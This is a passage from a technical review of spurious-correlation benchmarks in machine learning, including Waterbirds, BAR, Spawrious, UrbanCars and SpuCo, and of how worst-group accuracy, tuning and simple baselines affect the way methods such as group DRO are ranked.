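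Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO brings no improvement when the network fits its training data perfectly. That is true of CelebA, where both methods scored 41.1% on the worst group. It is nearly true of MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" are a spurious cue for contradiction, where ERM scored 65.7% and group DRO 66.4%. But on Waterbirds group DRO was 17 points ahead even in the standard regime. Two networks with no training error can still have learned different things, and group DRO's heavier weighting of small groups early in training may have had a lasting effect.

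Even with the strong penalty, group DRO's accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding a term to each group's loss:

adjusted loss of a group = average loss within the group + C / √(number of training images in the group)

With C set to 2, the value that worked best on the validation set, the extra term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Training therefore gives more weight to the small group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. Setting C to 4 overcorrected, and performance on the large groups got worse.

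### Group DRO against equal sampling

A simpler alternative is to draw training examples from each group equally often. Sagawa and colleagues compared the two after a wider search for good settings. These are the worst-group accuracies, with standard errors in brackets:

| Dataset | ERM | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (1.9) | 88.0% (1.3) | 91.4% (1.1) |
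| CelebA | 47.8% (3.7) | 83.3% (2.8) | 88.9% (2.3) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% (1.6) | 64.8% (1.6) | 77.7% (1.4) |

On Waterbirds, equal sampling achieved 24 of group DRO's 28 points of improvement. The remaining difference of 3.4 points is about 22 test images, and the standard errors account for the limited size of the test set but not for variation between training runs. On MultiNLI, equal sampling was no better than ERM. Sagawa and colleagues think it overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others.

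They also explain why fixed weights may not be enough. If the loss is a convex function of the network's parameters (roughly, bowl-shaped), some set of fixed weights always leads to the group DRO solution, but neural networks don't have convex losses. In a small counterexample with two data points, group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights gives 1.0.

The choice of network can matter more than the choice between these two methods. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (Vilouras, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that group DRO on Waterbirds reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.8% with ResNet-50 and 79.6% with the smaller ResNet-18.

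Group DRO also works to some extent with imperfect group labels. In another CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which produced 64 groups. Group DRO's accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% for ERM.

### Landbirds in the wrong class and stray birds

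An artefact of how the dataset was built can change the ranking of methods only if it helps or hurts some of them more than others. Labelling errors could plausibly do this. Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, found that the waterbird class included some landbirds, which they attributed to similar species names. They also found that some of the Places photographs already had birds in them, so an image labelled "landbird" might also show a waterbird. They corrected the labels, removed the images with extra birds by hand and released the corrected dataset.

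A later class list suggests which species were involved. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, sorted CUB's species into the same two classes for a related test. Their list still marks the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee as waterbirds, although all three are landbirds. All three names contain the letters "tern", and no species marked as a landbird has a name that does. A program that searched for those letters to find terns would make exactly these mistakes, though neither paper confirms that this happened.

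All three mislabeled species are labeled as waterbirds, the smaller class, so they make up a larger share of that class than of the 200 species overall. If they have an average number of photographs, they supply about 43 of the 642 test images of waterbirds on land, or nearly 7%. A network that correctly distinguished waterbirds from landbirds would classify them as landbirds and score at most about 93% on this group. A network could do better by learning the three species individually, because the training labels contain the same errors. Tuned group DRO had already reached 91.4%, so a difference of one or two points between the best methods may reflect how they handle these three species.

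On the corrected dataset, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues compared ERM and group DRO with their own method, MaskTune, which needs no group labels. MaskTune finds the parts of each image that most influenced an ERM network, hides them, and trains the network for one more pass so that it has to use other parts of the image.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 80.8% ± 1.3 | 94.0% ± 0.2 |
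| MaskTune | 86.4% ± 1.9 | 93.0% ± 0.7 |
| Group DRO | 89.3% ± 3.1 | 94.4% ± 0.7 |

They credit the two corrections with raising ERM's score from the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues had reported to 80.8%. Correcting the test labels can't directly account for most of that increase. ERM originally misclassified about 257 of the 642 waterbirds on land, so fixing 43 labels would add at most seven points. Cleaner training data and the removal of confusing images may have contributed, but so may different training settings. A fairer comparison would train the same network in the same way on both versions of the dataset.

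Group DRO still beats ERM on the corrected data, but by 8.5 points rather than 28. Because the gap is smaller, the ranking of methods that score between the two is more likely to be due to noise. MaskTune trails group DRO by less than the margin of error on group DRO's score.

Stray birds in the backgrounds could also affect some methods more than others. A network that recognises birds well may respond to a gull in the background of a landbird image and answer "waterbird", which would count as an error. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) avoids this problem by regenerating the dataset without backgrounds that contain birds.

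CUB's original species labels contain errors too. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) reports that correcting them raised accuracy at naming the species by 2–3%. The paper also dropped 119 images that belonged to none of the 200 species. These errors probably matter less in Waterbirds, since mistaking one gull for another leaves the image in the right class.

### Pasted birds and unlikely scenes

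A network can detect the cut-out edges, but an ERM network can't use them as a shortcut to the class, because every image in every group contains a pasted bird. The edges could still give an advantage to methods that separate the bird from its surroundings, since a sharp outline makes that easier.

The masks give some methods a more direct advantage, since most natural datasets have none. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) includes a comparison with an existing method that uses the masks. Methods that swap backgrounds during training have a further advantage because they make new bias-conflicting images by nearly the same process that produced the test images. On a natural dataset, their training images would look pasted, unlike the test images. These methods could therefore rank higher on Waterbirds than on a natural dataset. *SpurLens* (2025)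 points out that artificial-looking images may also cause errors in multimodal models that never trained on them.

The recipe also produces scenes that nobody would photograph, such as an albatross in a bamboo forest, but many real photographs do show waterbirds without water and landbirds with it. Wang and colleagues used a vision-language model to check unaltered CUB photographs for visible water. In one set of 500, the model found no water in 93 of the 208 waterbird photographs and found water in 133 of the 292 landbird photographs. These aren't natural rates, because the set covers species that other models had misclassified.

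A more serious difference is that the background in the test set carries no information about the bird, so a method that discards it loses nothing. In ordinary photographs, the surroundings can be useful evidence about an object, and Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues object to methods that discard context for this reason. If habitat were still somewhat informative in the test set, a method that only relies less on the background could overtake one that removes it.

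### Two coarse kinds of background

*Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) notes that each class contains more than ten species, while each kind of background comes from only two scene categories. Colour and texture are almost enough to tell a lake from a forest. The images therefore divide easily by background, which should favour methods that try to infer the groups without group labels.

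SAGE, a method by Luo and colleagues, sorts the images of each class into clusters by visual similarity, then generates extra images for the sparse clusters. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.5% on Waterbirds without group labels. When Luo and colleagues compared the clusters with the true backgrounds, 93.7% of images had the most common background in their own cluster.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because 86.0% of the combined training and validation images used for this check already have the most common background in their class. A single cluster per class would therefore score 86.0%. Clustering still removed more than half of the remaining mismatches. On MetaShift, a collection of cat and dog photographs with more varied settings, clustering raised the score from 63.2% to 72.5%, removing only a quarter of the mismatches. This supports the idea that coarse backgrounds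 make groups easier to infer, although the two datasets also differ in other ways.

### Class imbalance and the 240 conflicting images

Waterbirds make up only 23% of the training set. A network that ignored the background but favoured landbirds, the more common class, would also do badly on waterbirds, so the worst-group score measures more than reliance on the background. A method that balances the classes can raise that score without addressing the correlation between bird and background.

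Giving both classes equal total weight in training raises the share of waterbirds on land from 1.2% to 2.5% and lowers the share of landbirds on water from 3.8% to 2.5%. The smallest group then counts for twice as much, but the background still matches the class in 95% of the weighted data. Because the two effects are mixed, a ranking can change when some methods balance the classes and others don't. Comparing waterbirds on land with waterbirds on water would isolate the effect of the background better, because the class is the same in both groups.

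Most of the methods also depend on the 240 bias-conflicting training images. Equal sampling repeats them and group DRO gives them more weight, so both need at least a few. A variant called Waterbirds-100 removes them all, so nothing in the training data indicates whether the bird or the background is the target. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) uses this variant to test methods that get this information from annotations of the bird's location. It also replaces the balanced validation set, because that set would reveal the test distribution during tuning.

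Sagawa and colleagues released the script that builds the dataset, with options for the backgrounds and group sizes, so other researchers can make variants. Bell and colleagues, for instance, made Citybirds, which has urban and rural scenes. But rerunning the script with the original options doesn't reproduce the original images, because the random choices come out differently. The smallest group has only 56 training images, so a new random draw alone could shift the scores, and results from a regenerated copy aren't strictly comparable with those from the published one.

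## Other ways to inject a correlation: selective sampling, generated images and several cues at once

In Colored MNIST and Waterbirds, a program creates the correlation by editing every image. Dataset builders who want unedited photographs can instead create a correlation by choosing which ones to keep, while those who want more control can generate the images with a model. They can also include a second spurious attribute, which changes how mitigation methods behave.

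### Choosing photographs so that a correlation appears

Nam and colleagues built Biased Action Recognition (BAR) by selection. The target attribute is the person's action, and the spurious attribute is the place. They searched imSitu, a collection of web photographs labelled with actions and places, for actions that usually happen in one distinctive kind of place, and chose six.

| Action | Typical place | Training images | Evaluation images |
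| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Climbing | Rock wall | 326 | 105 |
| Diving | Underwater | 520 | 159 |
| Fishing | Water surface | 163 | 42 |
| Racing | Paved track | 336 | 132 |
| Throwing | Playing field | 317 | 85 |
| Vaulting | Sky | 279 | 131 |
| Total | | 1,941 | 654 |

The photographs came from imSitu, a second collection of action photographs, and Google Image Search. Crowd workers checked that each picture showed the action, decided whether it showed the typical place, and drew a box around the evidence. For fishing and vaulting, the water or sky had to fill more than 90% of the background. Pictures in the typical place became the training set, and the other usable pictures became the evaluation set.

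Apart from sorting errors, the training correlation is therefore 100%. Learning from Failure relies on bias-conflicting training images, which BAR excludes by design. The method still averaged 62.98% on the evaluation set, compared with 51.85% for ERM and 59.74% for ReBias, another method that needs no group labels. Nam and colleagues attribute the gain to extra weight on hard images. An image may be hard because the rock wall is barely visible or because the climber is tiny, and it's impossible to tell from the scores which reason applies. The scores are also noisy. ERM's accuracy on climbing, for example, was 59.05%, with a spread of 17.48 points over three runs.

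Many of the evaluation images may be bias-neutral, although Nam and colleagues expected most to be bias-conflicting. A person climbing a tree, for example, isn't in a place typical of any of the six actions, so if a network gets that image wrong, the error doesn't show that it relied on the place. The evaluation set also has no images of actions in their typical places, so it can't show how much accuracy drops when the place changes.

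Biased FFHQ is a selection of portraits from Flickr-Faces-HQ, a collection of face photographs. The target attribute is age and the spurious attribute is gender. In the training set, most of the young people are women and most of the old people are men. Depending on the version, 0.5% to 5% of the images are bias-conflicting, so reweighting methods have a few examples to use. At 0.5%, a rule based only on gender correctly classifies 199 of every 200 training images.

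Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) point out in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* that both datasets leave some groups out of the validation data. This makes them less useful for comparing methods that need those data for tuning.

### Why papers call these datasets "real-world"

Nam and colleagues call BAR a real-world dataset, and others have kept the label. *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports results on "2 synthetic and 3 real-world biased datasets" and uses BAR's climbers to illustrate its method.

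The name makes sense because the photographs are unedited and the cue is a whole scene, which is harder to describe or remove than a colour. The evaluation images also have no place labels, just as most natural datasets lack group labels. Nam and colleagues wanted to test methods under those conditions.

BAR's photographs are real, but the correlation in its training set is artificial. Climbers do tend to appear on rock walls, but Nam and colleagues removed the exceptions from the training set. Of the 2,595 images they kept across the whole dataset, 75% show the action in its typical place, and even that may not be the natural rate, since it depends on what they searched for. BAR and Biased FFHQ are both semi-synthetic, so a good score on either is evidence that a method can handle realistic cues at the correlation strength the builders chose.

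### Making natural datasets more severe

The practice continues in 2026, including with datasets that other researchers use as collected. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested a method for active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the unlabelled examples that a person should label next. One of their datasets is CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which the mention of an identity, such as a religion, is a spurious cue for toxicity. They changed the training set to these proportions:

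| | Mentions an identity | Does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Toxic** | 15,000 | 800 |
| **Not toxic** | 800 | 15,000 |

The main results table just uses the name CivilComments, but an appendix explains that the correlation was set to 95% and the class imbalance was removed. Balancing the classes avoids the problem that class imbalance causes in Waterbirds scores, but the resulting scores no longer apply to the comments in their original proportions.

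Chew and Wang's method takes a trial training step on the older data, then adjusts the model so that such a step also reduces the error on the newly labelled batch, which serves as a test. With one rule for choosing examples, accuracy on bias-conflicting comments was 63.1%, compared with 39.1% for ordinary active learning. In an experiment on images, the method's advantage grew with the share of bias-conflicting examples in each batch. How many of these examples a selection rule can find depends partly on how many the pool contains, so the gain on the original CivilComments could be quite different.

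Du, Zhao and Li (2026), in *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection*, trained only on the blonde women and non-blonde men in CelebA. This excludes the rare blond men, but also the many women with other hair colours. Hair colour and gender are then perfectly correlated in the real training images, so the target is as ambiguous as in Waterbirds-100.

Resolving this requires information from another source. Du and colleagues added about as many generated images as real ones, and trained a small network to weight the training images in a way that reduced error on a validation set with the same distribution as the test set. Weighting raised accuracy from 78.52% to 85.01%. With only five validation images per class, accuracy was 81.53%, so more than half of the gain depended on having a larger sample of the test distribution. A simpler method that weighted images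 with a classifier trained on the validation set reached 84.47%.

### Generating every image: Spawrious

Selecting from existing photographs can't supply combinations that nobody photographed. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) avoided this limit by using Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to generate 152,064 images of four dog breeds on six backgrounds. A program filled in a template with the breed, background, fur colour, pose and time of day. A second model then captioned each image, and the program discarded images whose captions lacked key words such as "dog".

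The suite has two types of correlation, each with an easy, a medium and a hard version. In a *one-to-one* correlation, each breed has its own usual background. In a *many-to-many* correlation, a pair of breeds shares a pair of backgrounds. The hard versions look like this:

| Breed | One-to-one: usual training background | One-to-one: test background | Many-to-many: training backgrounds | Many-to-many: test backgrounds |
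| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bulldog | Jungle | Mountain | Beach, snow | Desert, mountain |
| Dachshund | Mountain | Snow | Beach, snow | Desert, mountain |
| Labrador | Snow | Desert | Mountain, desert | Beach, snow |
| Corgi | Desert | Jungle | Mountain, desert | Beach, snow |

In the one-to-one version, the usual background accounts for 97% of each breed's images in one training environment and 87% in the other. The rest show the dogs on a beach, which is equally common for all four breeds and so doesn't indicate the breed. No training image shows a breed on another breed's usual background.

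In the many-to-many version, the background narrows the answer to two breeds. Bulldogs and dachshunds share backgrounds, so a network has to learn the difference between them, but it can tell a bulldog from a labrador by the background alone. At test time the two pairs of breeds swap backgrounds, so a network that always used the background to choose the pair would get every image wrong.

Lynch and colleagues compared six methods, starting from networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. CORAL, CausIRL and MMD-AAE are all designed to give a network's features similar distributions in both training environments.

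| Method | One-to-one hard, ResNet-50 | Many-to-many hard, ResNet-50 | Average of six versions, ResNet-50 | Average of six versions, ResNet-18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 71.32% | 58.70% | 70.16% | 63.09% |
| Group DRO | 76.99% | 60.86% | 72.56% | 63.53% |
| IRM | 74.90% | 60.93% | 71.94% | 60.57% |
| CORAL | 79.65% | 67.97% | 77.46% | 70.75% |
| CausIRL | 80.40% | 68.93% | 77.20% | 70.52% |
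| MMD-AAE | 72.66% | 54.39% | 70.20% | 71.93% |

Every method scored 98–99% on new images with the training correlation. According to the paper's conclusion, accuracy is below 70% on the hard versions, but with ResNet-50 this is true only of the many-to-many version. The ranking also depends on the network. MMD-AAE has the best average with ResNet-18, but with ResNet-50 it is only slightly above ERM, which has the lowest.

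The small benefit from IRM on the hard many-to-many version is unsurprising, because each background occurs in only one of the two training environments. Bulldogs, for example, are on beaches in the first and in snow in the second. IRM can't rule out such a cue, as Guo and colleagues found with CMNIST+. Group DRO is also at a disadvantage, because the implementation used here treats each environment as a group and doesn't identify badly classified combinations of breed and background.

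Lynch and colleagues chose the combinations for each difficulty level by how badly ERM did on them, and they offer no theory of why some are harder. With ResNet-50, ERM did worse on the medium many-to-many version (53.05%) than on the hard one.

With a generator, the builders can make 3,168 images of any combination they want, without cut-out edges. But they have to trust it to draw the right breed, because the caption check only confirms that an image contains a dog. The labels are at least consistent, because a network couldn't score 98% on breeds that share backgrounds if the generator often mixed them up. Images of one breed could still share other features, such as a particular drawing style, and a network could learn those as an extra cue.

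### Two cues at once: UrbanCars

The X-rays in the pneumonia study had several possible cues to which hospital they came from, including metal tokens and differences between scanners. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built UrbanCars to test what happens when a method addresses only one of several cues.

Each image shows a car pasted onto a scene, with another object to its right. The target attribute is whether the car is an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. The background may be urban (an alley) or rural (a forest road), and so may the object (a fire hydrant or a cow). In training, each of these two cues matches the car 95% of the time, independently of the other:

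| Background | Object | Share of each class in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matches | Matches | 90.25% |
| Mismatched | Matches | 4.75% |
| Matches | Mismatched | 4.75% |
| Mismatched | Mismatched | 0.25% |

The last row contains only about 20 of the roughly 8,000 training images. Worst-group accuracy would mostly reflect that row, so Li and colleagues measured each cue's effect separately. They calculated how many points accuracy drops from its level on the training mix of groups when one or both cues are mismatched.

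| Method | Accuracy on training mix | Drop: background mismatched | Drop: object mismatched | Drop: both mismatched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, labels for both cues | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Learning from Failure, no labels | 97.2% | 11.6 | 18.4 | 63.2 |

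Under ERM, the two cues together reduce accuracy by far more than the sum of their separate effects. A network usually classifies the car correctly when one cue is misleading, but it is only 28% accurate when both are.

When group DRO has labels for only one cue, its objective makes the network rely less on that cue and more on the other. Suppose the labels cover only the background, so that urban cars on rural backgrounds form one group. The object still matches the car 95% of the time in that group, as in every other. Relying more on the object can therefore reduce the loss in every group, including the worst one.

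The drop with both cues mismatched fell from 69.2 points to about 55, so the reliance does not simply move from one cue to the other. The size of the effect also varies by method. Retraining the last layer with background labels raised the drop for mismatched objects only from 11.3 to 13.6 points, while discarding images until the groups defined by object labels were equal in size raised the drop for mismatched backgrounds from 15.4 to 60.2 points. The second method discards about 90% of the training set, so some of the increase may come from having less data.

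Methods that infer groups from early mistakes face a different problem, because a network learns the two cues at different times. After one pass through the training data, ERM's answers agreed with the background in 82.6% of the balanced validation images and with the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network briefly, then trains again with more weight on the images it got wrong. Its results depended on when the first stage ended:

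| Length of JTT's first stage | Drop: background mismatched | Drop: object mismatched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One pass | 8.1 | 13.3 |
| Two passes | 23.3 | 5.3 |

Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, reduced all three drops to between 2.1 and 5.9 points without labels for individual images. Using it requires knowing what the cues are, because it swaps backgrounds and objects between classes during training. On UrbanCars, this gives it the same advantage that background-swapping methods have on Waterbirds.

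Treating the two cues as independent is also a simplification. A hospital's tokens and scanners both depend on the hospital, so an X-ray from elsewhere is likely to mismatch on both. ERM does worst on UrbanCars when both cues mismatch.

### More classes and slower cues: SpuCo

Joshi and colleagues made two datasets with four classes each. SpuCoAnimals uses unedited ImageNet photographs, selected so that waterbirds are mostly on water, landbirds on land, small dogs indoors and big dogs outdoors. Each class has 10,500 training images, with 20 bias-aligned images for every bias-conflicting one. A network pretrained on ImageNet may already have been trained on the test images, so Joshi and colleagues started from a network pretrained on other data.

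SpuCoSun reverses the roles in Waterbirds, so the scene is the target and an object in it is the spurious attribute. The scenes are real photographs of recreational, residential, cultural and infrastructure sites, and a generative model supplies the objects. Recreational scenes, for instance, usually contain sports equipment. The usual object appears in 98.5% of each class, and each of the other three kinds appears in 0.5%. The paper gives 28,092 as the number of training images per class in one place and as the total in another, so each rare group has either about 140 images or about 35.

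There are two versions, which differ only in the objects. In the fast version, the sports equipment is always a golf ball. In the slow version, it may be a basketball, a golf ball or a tennis ball, so a network takes longer to learn it. In both versions, the object is easier to learn than the scene.

| Method | Group labels for training data | Worst-group accuracy, fast cue | Worst-group accuracy, slow cue |
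| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | No | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| JTT | Inferred | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | Inferred | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| EIIL | Inferred | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| Group balancing | Yes | 64.4% | 69.9% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 64.7% | 65.5% |
| PDE | Yes | 66.0% | 67.6% |

The slow cue does less harm to ERM but makes groups harder to infer. On average across three methods of each kind, methods that infer group labels score almost as well as methods that use real ones with the fast cue (64.7% against 65.0%), but about six points worse with the slow cue (61.3% against 67.7%). Joshi and colleagues explain that a network learning a slow cue also uses some features of the target early on, so its early mistakes no longer identify the bias-conflicting images. They confirmed that the inference methods assigned more of those images to the wrong group with the slow cue.

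The evidence for this comes mainly from JTT and SPARE. EIIL did slightly better with the slow cue, where it matched group DRO, which used the real group labels. Even so, the result suggests that Learning from Failure and similar methods may succeed on Colored MNIST partly because networks learn colour quickly.

Joshi and colleagues also found that the gap between average and worst-group accuracy widens as the number of groups increases. For PDE, the best method on three of their five datasets, the gap was 1 to 2 points on Waterbirds and CelebA (four groups), about 8 on UrbanCars and SpuCoAnimals (eight groups), and 10 on SpuCoSun (sixteen groups). They acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled, since the datasets differ in many other ways.

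Chance also explains part of the trend. SpuCoSun has about 250 test images per group. If a network's true accuracy were 75% on all sixteen groups, chance alone would put the lowest measured score about five points below that. On Waterbirds, which has fewer and larger groups, the same effect is about one point. Worst-group scores are therefore hard to compare between datasets with different numbers of groups.

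### The construction choices side by side

| Dataset | Source of images or text | Spurious cues | Training correlation | What the builders control | Realism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BAR | Selected web photographs | Place | 100% | Which photographs to keep | Unedited images, no exceptions in training |
| Biased FFHQ | Selected portraits | Gender | 95–99.5% | Mix of groups | Unedited images, chosen severity |
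| CivilComments as reset by Chew and Wang | Selected online comments | Mention of an identity | 95% | Mix of groups and class balance | Real comments, altered proportions |
| CelebA as restricted by Du and colleagues | Selected portraits plus generated images | Gender | 100% in the real images | Which groups to leave out | Two natural groups missing from the real images |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | Fully generated | Background | 87% and 97% | Any combination, in any number | Whole scenes, but with the generator's habits |
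| Spawrious, many-to-many | Fully generated | Background | 100% between pairs of breeds and pairs of backgrounds | Any combination, in any number | As above, with a complete reversal at test |
| UrbanCars | Cars and objects pasted onto photographs | Background and object | 95% each | Each cue separately | Visible pasting, independent cues |
| SpuCoAnimals | Selected ImageNet photographs | Background | About 95% | Mix of groups | Unedited images, chosen severity |
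| SpuCoSun | Photographs with generated objects | Object | 98.5% | Mix of groups and how fast a network learns the cue | Real scenes, artificial objects |

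## Scoring a method: measures, tuning and baselines

Researchers comparing methods on a biased dataset have to choose a score, the data they may use to tune each method, and the baselines. Each choice can change which method ranks first.

### Several scores for one network

The example below uses real counts from Waterbirds and invented accuracies for a network trained on it. These accuracies give the same average and worst-group scores as the ERM network that Sagawa and colleagues trained.

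| Group | Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 99.5% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | 80% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | 60% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | 95% |

The usual average accuracy on Waterbirds weights each group by its share of the training set:

average = (3,498 × 0.995 + 184 × 0.80 + 56 × 0.60 + 1,057 × 0.95) / 4,795 = 97.3%

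Now suppose that a mitigation method raises accuracy on waterbirds on land from 60% to 90% and changes nothing else. Four common scores respond very differently:

| Score | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average weighted by training proportions | 97.3% | 97.6% |
| Accuracy on the whole balanced test set | 87.0% | 90.4% |
| Accuracy on bias-conflicting test images | 75.6% | 82.2% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 60% | 80% |

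The weighted average estimates how well the network would do on new data that resemble the training data. The improvement barely raises this average, and a loss of half a point on landbirds on land would cancel the gain.

Half of the images in the balanced test set are bias-aligned, and high accuracy on those can hide failures on the rest. The classes are also not balanced, since landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one. If all four groups counted equally, the first network would score 83.6% instead of 87.0%.

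Accuracy on bias-conflicting images excludes the aligned images, so it can't show whether a method has damaged performance on them. A network that always answered the opposite of what the background suggests would score 100%.

Worst-group accuracy rises by 20 points rather than 30, because landbirds on water become the worst group. Further progress on waterbirds on land would not change worst-group accuracy. A network with 60% accuracy on every group would have the same worst-group score as the first network, although it would be far less useful. Papers therefore usually report the weighted average alongside worst-group accuracy.

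### How precise a worst-group score is

The smallest test group limits the precision of a worst-group score:

standard error = √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of test images in the group)

With 642 waterbirds on land, the standard error at an accuracy of 90% is 1.2 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 87.7% to 92.3%. With CelebA's 180 blond men, the interval is nearly twice as wide.

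If two methods both score about 90% on separate samples of 642 birds, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 1.7 points. In practice, the methods are tested on the same images, which allows a more precise comparison. If two networks classify only 40 of the 642 birds differently, for example, the standard error of the difference is about one point. Calculating this requires the individual predictions, and most papers print only the scores.

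The margins in results tables usually measure how much the score varies when researchers repeat the training. All the repetitions use the same test images, so a margin of ±0.1 doesn't mean the score would stay within 0.1 points on new bird images.

### Choosing the settings

Every method has settings, such as the learning rate, the regularisation strength and when to stop training. Researchers usually try several combinations and keep the one that does best on a validation set. When training and test data differ, the choice of validation set can determine the result.

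Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both helped to develop IRM, demonstrated this on the two-colour version of Colored MNIST in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each of ERM and IRM, and selected the best combination in three ways. Each score is the average of three tests, one for each choice of test environment.

| Source of the validation images | ERM | IRM |
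| --- | --- | --- |
| The training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment, held out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| The test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

The 52% in the first row reflects which cue works better in training, not random guessing. When the environment with reversed colours is used for testing, colour is the better cue in training, but following it gives 10% accuracy at test. When either of the other environments is used for testing, the reversed one is part of the training data, so colour is right only 45% or 50% of the time in training. The digit is then the better cue, and following it gives 75%. A network that always followed the better training cue would average 53.3% across the three tests, close to both measured scores.

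IRM's large lead appears only when the validation images come from the test environment. Validating on a held-out training environment doesn't help, because that leaves one environment to train on, and a network can't learn from a single environment that the link between colour and label is unstable. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its settings, and that researchers who tune on the test distribution should say so when they report their scores.

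Waterbirds helps in a similar way through its balanced validation set. Sagawa and colleagues say that they chose this design to compare methods under stable settings, and that in practice a validation set would usually be a random part of the training data. Such a set would contain about 14 waterbirds on land instead of 133. If accuracy on that group were 60%, the standard error would be 13 percentage points, so choosing settings by worst-group accuracy would depend largely on chance.

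Tuning for worst-group accuracy also requires group labels, so somebody must already have identified the spurious attribute. That is often the difficult part, as with the two makes of scanner at Mount Sinai.

Using group labels for validation can greatly improve a method's score. Luo and colleagues list CelebA results for two methods that don't use group labels in training, JTT and Learning from Failure. With group labels for validation, their worst-group accuracies were 81.1% and 77.2%. Without them, the scores were 40.6% and 24.4%, both below plain ERM's 44.6%. Luo and colleagues copied these numbers from earlier papers, and their table gives each method the same average accuracy in both cases, so at least some of the averages are probably wrong, but the gap in worst-group accuracy is still too large to ignore. Idrissi and colleagues likewise found that group labels matter more for choosing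 settings than for training.

Papers differ on which methods they count as using validation group labels. Luo and colleagues, and Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, class JTT's 86.7% on Waterbirds as a result obtained with these labels. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, list the same 86.7% among methods that use none, next to their own.

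Even without group labels, a balanced validation set provides information about the test data. Half of its images are bias-conflicting, so a network that ignores the background tends to score higher on plain accuracy. Li and colleagues also use validation images to learn the correction that their method applies to a network's features. Both they and Luo and colleagues mark their methods as free of group labels, but Luo and colleagues' method, SAGE, works under considerably stricter conditions because it doesn't use the validation set at all.

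Researchers can tune a method without group labels. Garg and colleagues' method sorts images into branches by whether the network classified them correctly, and they choose its settings by accuracy on the worst branch of the validation set. A simpler rule is to choose the settings with the best accuracy on the worst *class*, which needs only the ordinary labels. In the worked example, if the validation set had the same proportions as the training set, the improvement on waterbirds on land would raise accuracy on the waterbird class by 1.5 points, over four times as much as it raises the overall average. This rule is less direct than worst-group accuracy, but a practitioner can use it without knowing what the bias is.

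### Simple baselines that caught up

Between 2020 and 2023, four studies showed that much of the apparent progress disappeared when researchers ran simple methods carefully.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built the DomainBed test suite for their study of tuning. It contains seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They trained 45,900 networks to compare nine algorithms, including ERM, IRM and group DRO, on domains left out of training. When they tuned the algorithms on validation images from the training domains, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy and the other eight averaged between 65.5% and 67.2%. Their ERM also beat the best published results on four of the datasets. On PACS, which has four styles of picture, it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. They attribute this partly to a larger network and stronger data augmentation, and accept that rival methods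 might gain from the same changes.

DomainBed provides limited evidence about injected bias, because Colored MNIST is the only one of its seven datasets in which the relation between image and label changes between domains. Colored MNIST also strongly affects the overall ranking. With validation images from the test domain, IRM averages 69.2% and ERM 68.9% over all seven datasets. Without Colored MNIST, IRM would be almost two points behind.

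Idrissi and colleagues found that simple data balancing mostly matched more elaborate methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. On Waterbirds, cutting every group to the size of the smallest leaves only 224 of the 4,795 training images, yet a network trained on them had a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%. This baseline trains quickly and needs nothing special except the group labels.

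Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining is almost as simple. These are the worst-group accuracies that Li and colleagues list for it and for group DRO:

| Dataset | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- |
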